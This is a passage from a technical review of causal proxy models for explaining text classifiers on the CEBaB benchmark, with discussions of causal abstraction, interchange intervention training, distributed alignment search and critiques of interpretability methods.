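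For BERT, CPM-IN's L2 error is 0.98 with one concept hidden and 1.01 with two. MCCE's is about the same, at 0.99 and 1.02, while S-Learner's rises from 1.10 to 1.29. CPM-IN is probably less affected than S-Learner because it reads the whole review, so it can still use a complaint about noise when nobody has labeled the noise. Gao and Chen report that CPM-IN loses more accuracy on cosine distance, where MCCE has a clear advantage with two concepts hidden.

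CPM-IN also beat S-Learner in the rerun, but by a smaller margin. Wu and colleagues found that CPM-IN's L2 error was 38% lower than S-Learner's with human-created pairs and all concepts visible. In the rerun, it was 11% lower with one concept hidden and 22% lower with two. The errors were also much larger than in the earlier studies (the matching baseline's was 1.52), so Gao and Chen may have measured the outputs on another scale. They also describe training the proxy only on its counterfactual loss, without the loss that keeps its ordinary predictions close to N's.

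### Whether human edits are a fair test

CEBaB treats a crowdworker's edit as the text that the diner would have written. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that this rewards methods for editing the way people do. A language model asked to make the service good changes only a few words, as the workers did, and N then gives the two edits similar ratings. In their view, a low error shows that the model imitates human editing well, which is different from predicting a causal effect. Two of the four researchers, Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart, also worked on the 2023 study that found language models to be the best explainers on CEBaB.

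The benchmark uses generated texts so that it can also generate their counterfactuals. A set of equations with random noise first determines the concept values for an imaginary person. GPT-4o then writes a text from those values, a short persona and a template. To produce a counterfactual, the program keeps the noise, persona and template fixed, changes one concept, recalculates every concept that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. The three datasets are interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of medical symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has at least eight concepts.

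On these datasets, the best matching method has an average error of 0.34 over the three distances and five explained models, compared with 0.55 for counterfactuals written by a language model. This method compares texts using a network trained to predict the same label as the explained model. The order was the opposite on CEBaB, where Gat and colleagues found errors of 0.30 for ChatGPT with examples and 0.52 for their learned matching. A method similar to the best one here did no better on CEBaB, on average, than random matches.

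Imitation of human editing is one possible explanation, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The texts are longer and harder to edit consistently. Changing one concept can also alter others. In the job applications, gender affects education and work experience, and a language model editing the text can't know how large those changes should be. Matching also has an advantage because its candidates come from the same generator as the reference texts. Toker and colleagues regard this as a legitimate strength, and with real data the candidates would also come from the same population as the text being explained.

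They did not test causal proxy models. They chose methods that had done well on CEBaB and had user-friendly code, so the omission is not evidence against the proxies. Any implications of their argument for the proxies have to be inferred. For the proxies trained on human-created pairs, the training and test edits came from the same pool of crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions. Part of the drop in BERT's L2 error from about 0.60 to 0.45 may therefore come from learning how these workers edit, and CEBaB can't separate that from better knowledge of N. This objection applies less to the proxies trained on sampled pairs, which never trained on the edits, although the edits were used to help decide when to stop training.

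The new datasets provide no counterfactuals for training, so a proxy would have to rely on sampled pairs. A proxy trained that way behaves much like a smoothed form of matching, and matching did well on these datasets. But Wu and colleagues' sampling rule keeps every other concept fixed. Applied to the job applications, it would pair a man with a woman who has the same education and experience, so the proxy would miss the part of gender's effect that passes through those two concepts. To capture that part, the rule would need to let them vary.

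## What the proxy's hidden states show, and the relation to causal abstraction

CPM-IN and CPM-HI predict concept effects about equally well, but only CPM-HI gives each concept a known place in its hidden state. Wu and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer CPM-HI, because researchers can examine what passes through the food site or the service site alone. They did this in detail for one example sentence and also tried removing a concept from the proxy's predictions on the test reviews.

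### Which words act through which site

Integrated gradients is a method for estimating how much each word contributed to a network's output. It starts from a blank text that contains only padding and gradually turns it into the real text. At each step, it measures the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input number. For input number j, the score is

IG_j(x) = (x_j − b_j) × the average of ∂P/∂x_j on the way from b to x,

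where b is the blank text. A word's score is the sum over all the numbers that represent it.

Wu and colleagues restrict the method to one concept by counting only the part of the gradient that passes through the concept's site:

∂P/∂x_j through H_C = ∂P/∂H_C · ∂H_C/∂x_j.

The last factor measures how much the word changes the site, and the factor before it measures how much the site changes the output, so a word needs both effects to get a large score.

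Their example is a review that complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. The output of interest is a rating of four or five stars. The scores through each site should therefore be negative for ambiance and noise and positive for food and service.

| Network | Ambiance | Food | Noise | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
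| CPM-HI without the interchange loss | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| CPM-HI without the classification loss | −0.24 | +1.11 | −0.98 | +1.16 |
| Full CPM-HI | −0.61 | −0.88 | −1.34 | +1.75 |

All four networks predict a neutral rating, but only CPM-HI without the classification loss has the right sign for every concept. In that version, "loud" has the most negative score for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" have the most positive scores for service, but "delicious" also scores positively for service. Wu and colleagues call this a mistake and suggest that such displays could help with debugging. If the service site contains some of the praise for the pasta, swapping it into another review would also transfer some of that praise.

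The full model has a food score of −0.88, even though the review praises the food. Wu and colleagues report this result in an appendix without explaining the sign. They also report food scores from earlier in training, which were +1.54 after the second pass through the data and +0.62 after the sixth. The negative score may come from the blank text, since the scores measure changes from it and nobody knows what the food site contains when the text is blank. It's also possible that praise for the pasta now reaches the output through the service site. The example is therefore weak evidence that the sites keep the concepts separate.

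### Setting a concept to unknown

The other experiment uses the BERT proxy and the whole test set. For each review, Wu and colleagues replaced the activations at the food site with those from a review that gives no verdict on the food. They call this debiasing, because the same swap could stop a classifier from using a concept it should ignore. The swap weakened the correlation between the food label and the predicted sentiment by 57.5%.

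The correlations for the other concepts changed too, which Wu and colleagues treat as a side effect for future work to reduce. But even a perfect swap could change them, because once food no longer affects the rating, each of the other concepts accounts for more of the remaining variation. Some correlation with food would probably remain, because diners who dislike the food often dislike the service, which still affects the rating. A better test would compare the outputs after the swap with N's outputs on edits that hide the opinion of the food.

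The prediction errors on CEBaB are stronger evidence. CPM-HI's source reviews can differ from the base on any other concept, so its error should rise if the sites carry much information beyond their own concept. CPM-IN uses no source review, so it can't have this problem. With human-created pairs, the two variants have the same L2 error for BERT, so information about other concepts at these sites probably adds little error on average.

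### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a network's computation. The two must give the same outputs for ordinary inputs and respond in the same way to matching interventions.

Take a causal model that adds three numbers in two steps. It first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. Two small networks also add three numbers correctly:

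- Network A has one neuron for a + b and one for c, and adds them.
- Network B has one neuron for a and one for b + c, and adds them.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the networks, even though their outputs are the same for every ordinary input. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 2), for which S is 9. If S takes its value from the source, the causal model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Copying the a + b neuron from the source in Network A also gives 12. In Network B, copying the neuron for a gives 4 + 5 = 9, and copying the neuron for b + c gives 1 + 7 = 8. The two-step model therefore describes Network A but not Network B.

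A single match could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes whether two statements are both true. It answers correctly for all four possible inputs, but its output matches the causal model's after only 81.25% of the swaps.

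### Interchange intervention training and its guarantee

Researchers first used these swaps to analyze networks that were already trained. In interchange intervention training (IIT), the method that CPM-HI adapts, the researcher writes a causal model and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. The causal model's output after a swap is then the training target for the network's output after the same swap. In the example with two statements, a single training update raised interchange intervention accuracy to 100%.

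Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero over all pairs of base and source inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. The result applies to one intermediate variable at a time. The converse is false, since the network in the example had a loss above zero even when all its swaps matched.

The method can also improve a network's ordinary predictions. In one task, a handwritten digit indicates which of three other digits the network should report. On combinations missing from the training data, a network with standard training got 0% right and one with IIT got 94%.

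The guarantee doesn't depend on whether the causal model describes the world correctly. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) used IIT to predict the blood sugar of simulated diabetes patients. IIT lowered the prediction error, but they warn that the same training would also align a network with a mistaken causal model.

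### What the guarantee means for CPM-HI

In IIT, the researcher supplies the causal model, as Tomaszewski (2026) notes in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*. CPM-HI has no such model, because nobody has written a rule that turns the verdicts on food, service, ambiance and noise into N's rating. Its targets are instead N's outputs on approximate counterfactuals. These include N's rating for the friendly-waiter edit but don't show how N combines the service with the food.

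The training implies a limited causal model. Its inputs are a review and a verdict on the service, and its output is N's rating for the version of the review with that verdict. If P matched this model for every base and source, P's service site would play the role of the service variable, and any two sources with the same verdict on service would have the same effect. This would be a fact only about P, because the implied model uses N's outputs and doesn't depend on how N computes them.

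In practice, P can't match every target, because the same swap can have several targets. The loss also stays above zero even when P's probabilities equal N's, unless N is completely certain of its rating. The guarantee for CPM-HI therefore describes an ideal, and the ICaCE error is a better guide to how closely a trained proxy approaches it. Training swaps one concept at a time, so it doesn't guarantee anything about swapping food and service together.

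### Whether the proxy's mechanism is N's

The main objection to reading CPM-HI's hidden states as an explanation of N is that training put the concepts there. N may not have a service variable, or may use it differently from CPM-HI.

P learns about N only from N's outputs on reviews and their edits, and, as with networks A and B, two networks can agree on all of these outputs while computing them differently. P starts with N's weights, but the same swap has little effect in N, so N did not already have this organization at the chosen sites. A proxy can therefore support the claim that bad service lowered a review's rating by one star, but it can't show which hidden states in N were responsible. The word scores for "loud" and "friendly" also describe P's computation rather than N's.

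Wu and colleagues set out to explain the causal role that a model's representations play in its behavior, but CPM-HI can do this only for itself. They propose deploying the proxy in place of N, since it rates reviews about as well and predicts its own concept effects better than it predicts N's. The sites would then belong to the network that produces the ratings. This answers the objection for a new classifier, provided that the sites do separate the concepts, and the full model's food score leaves some doubt about that.

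### Searching for the concept in N itself

Another approach is to leave N unchanged and look for the concept in its hidden state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on causal proxy models. DAS allows for variables that are spread over many neurons.

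Suppose Network C also adds three numbers, but its first neuron holds S + 2c and its second holds 2S − c. Its output is 0.6 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, which equals S + c. For the base and source above, copying the first neuron gives 8.4 and copying the second gives 8.6, instead of 12. However, S is still present as a combination of the two neurons, (first + 2 × second) / 5. Changing this combination from 3 to 9 while keeping c at 3 sets both neurons to 15, and the output is 12.

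DAS finds such combinations by training:

1. The network processes the base and the source, and the program records both hidden states at a chosen layer.
2. The program multiplies both states by a rotation matrix R, which describes them along new directions without losing information.
3. It replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, reverses the rotation, and lets the network finish its computation.
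4. It compares the output with the causal model's output after the same swap and adjusts only R.

The researcher has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the number of coordinates and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and some contain a negation. The causal model has one variable for the negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. Using 256 directions in layer 9 for each variable, DAS reached 100% accuracy, while the closest match using individual neurons reached 51%. But a further search could split the directions for word implication almost perfectly into one part for each word, so those directions recorded the two words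 rather than the relation between them.

A site in CPM-HI could have a similar structure. It might store several details about the waiter, which later layers combine into a verdict.

| | CPM-HI | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The weights of a copy of N | A rotation of N's hidden state |
| Whose mechanism it describes | The proxy's | N's, if the match is genuine |
| Target after a swap | N's output on an approximate counterfactual | The output of a written-out causal model |
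| Data | Pairs of texts that differ in one concept, plus concept labels | Inputs for which the causal model's variables are known |
| Access to N | Its weights, to start the copy, and its outputs | Its hidden states and gradients |
| Place of the concept | A fixed slice of neurons | Learned directions across a layer's neurons |

The failed swap in N shows only that N's rating depends little on those slices. N could still represent service along other directions, and a method like DAS might find them. The search would need a causal model of the ratings, or it could use CPM-HI's targets and train only a rotation. Wu and colleagues don't report trying this.

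### Objections to distributed alignment search

DAS describes N only if N uses the directions that DAS finds, and a flexible enough search might succeed even when N does not use them. Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks that performed at chance on a task about equal and unequal pairs. DAS could not raise the interchange intervention accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search.

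Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) extended this concern to more flexible searches in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In language models with random weights, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task the models could not perform. The proof does not apply when DAS is restricted to rotations, but that restriction assumes that networks store concepts along linear directions, and some evidence suggests that they don't always do so.

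In 2024, Makelov and others raised a problem that also affects straight directions. A search can combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Swapping values along the combined direction changes the output as predicted, even though the network never used the two together. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Finding such a part is therefore not enough to show that the result is an illusion.

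Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, argue that the problem is wider, because both directions can be active in normal use and still be unrelated. They trained a mapping on the language model Pythia so that swapping the gender of a sentence's subject changed the verb from singular to plural. English has no such rule, and Pythia doesn't follow one. The mapping was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, adding a linear step on two coordinates. They also prove that rotations alone can produce such false matches under stricter conditions.

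Sutter and colleagues' other main example is harder to recognize as false. In Llama 3.1, they found two dimensions that seemed to hold the carried one in two-digit addition, and swapping them changed the sum by ten as predicted. Yet removing them lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They take this as strong evidence that the model doesn't need these dimensions to add, though they note that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

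DAS remains in use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses a learned subspace of this kind to study how Llama does arithmetic. But *PLOT* (2026) cautions that high accuracy on the tested pairs doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this measure covers only the final output, not the causal model's variables or the connections between them.

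Edited texts provide a further check, and CEBaB already uses them to score explanation methods. They would expose the false gender rule, because changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence itself doesn't make Pythia give a plural verb the higher probability. The carried rule would pass this check, because the swap gives the same answer as a real change to the numbers. For the same reason, a low ICaCE error supports a proxy's estimate of how much service matters to N, but it can't confirm that N represents service the way the proxy does.
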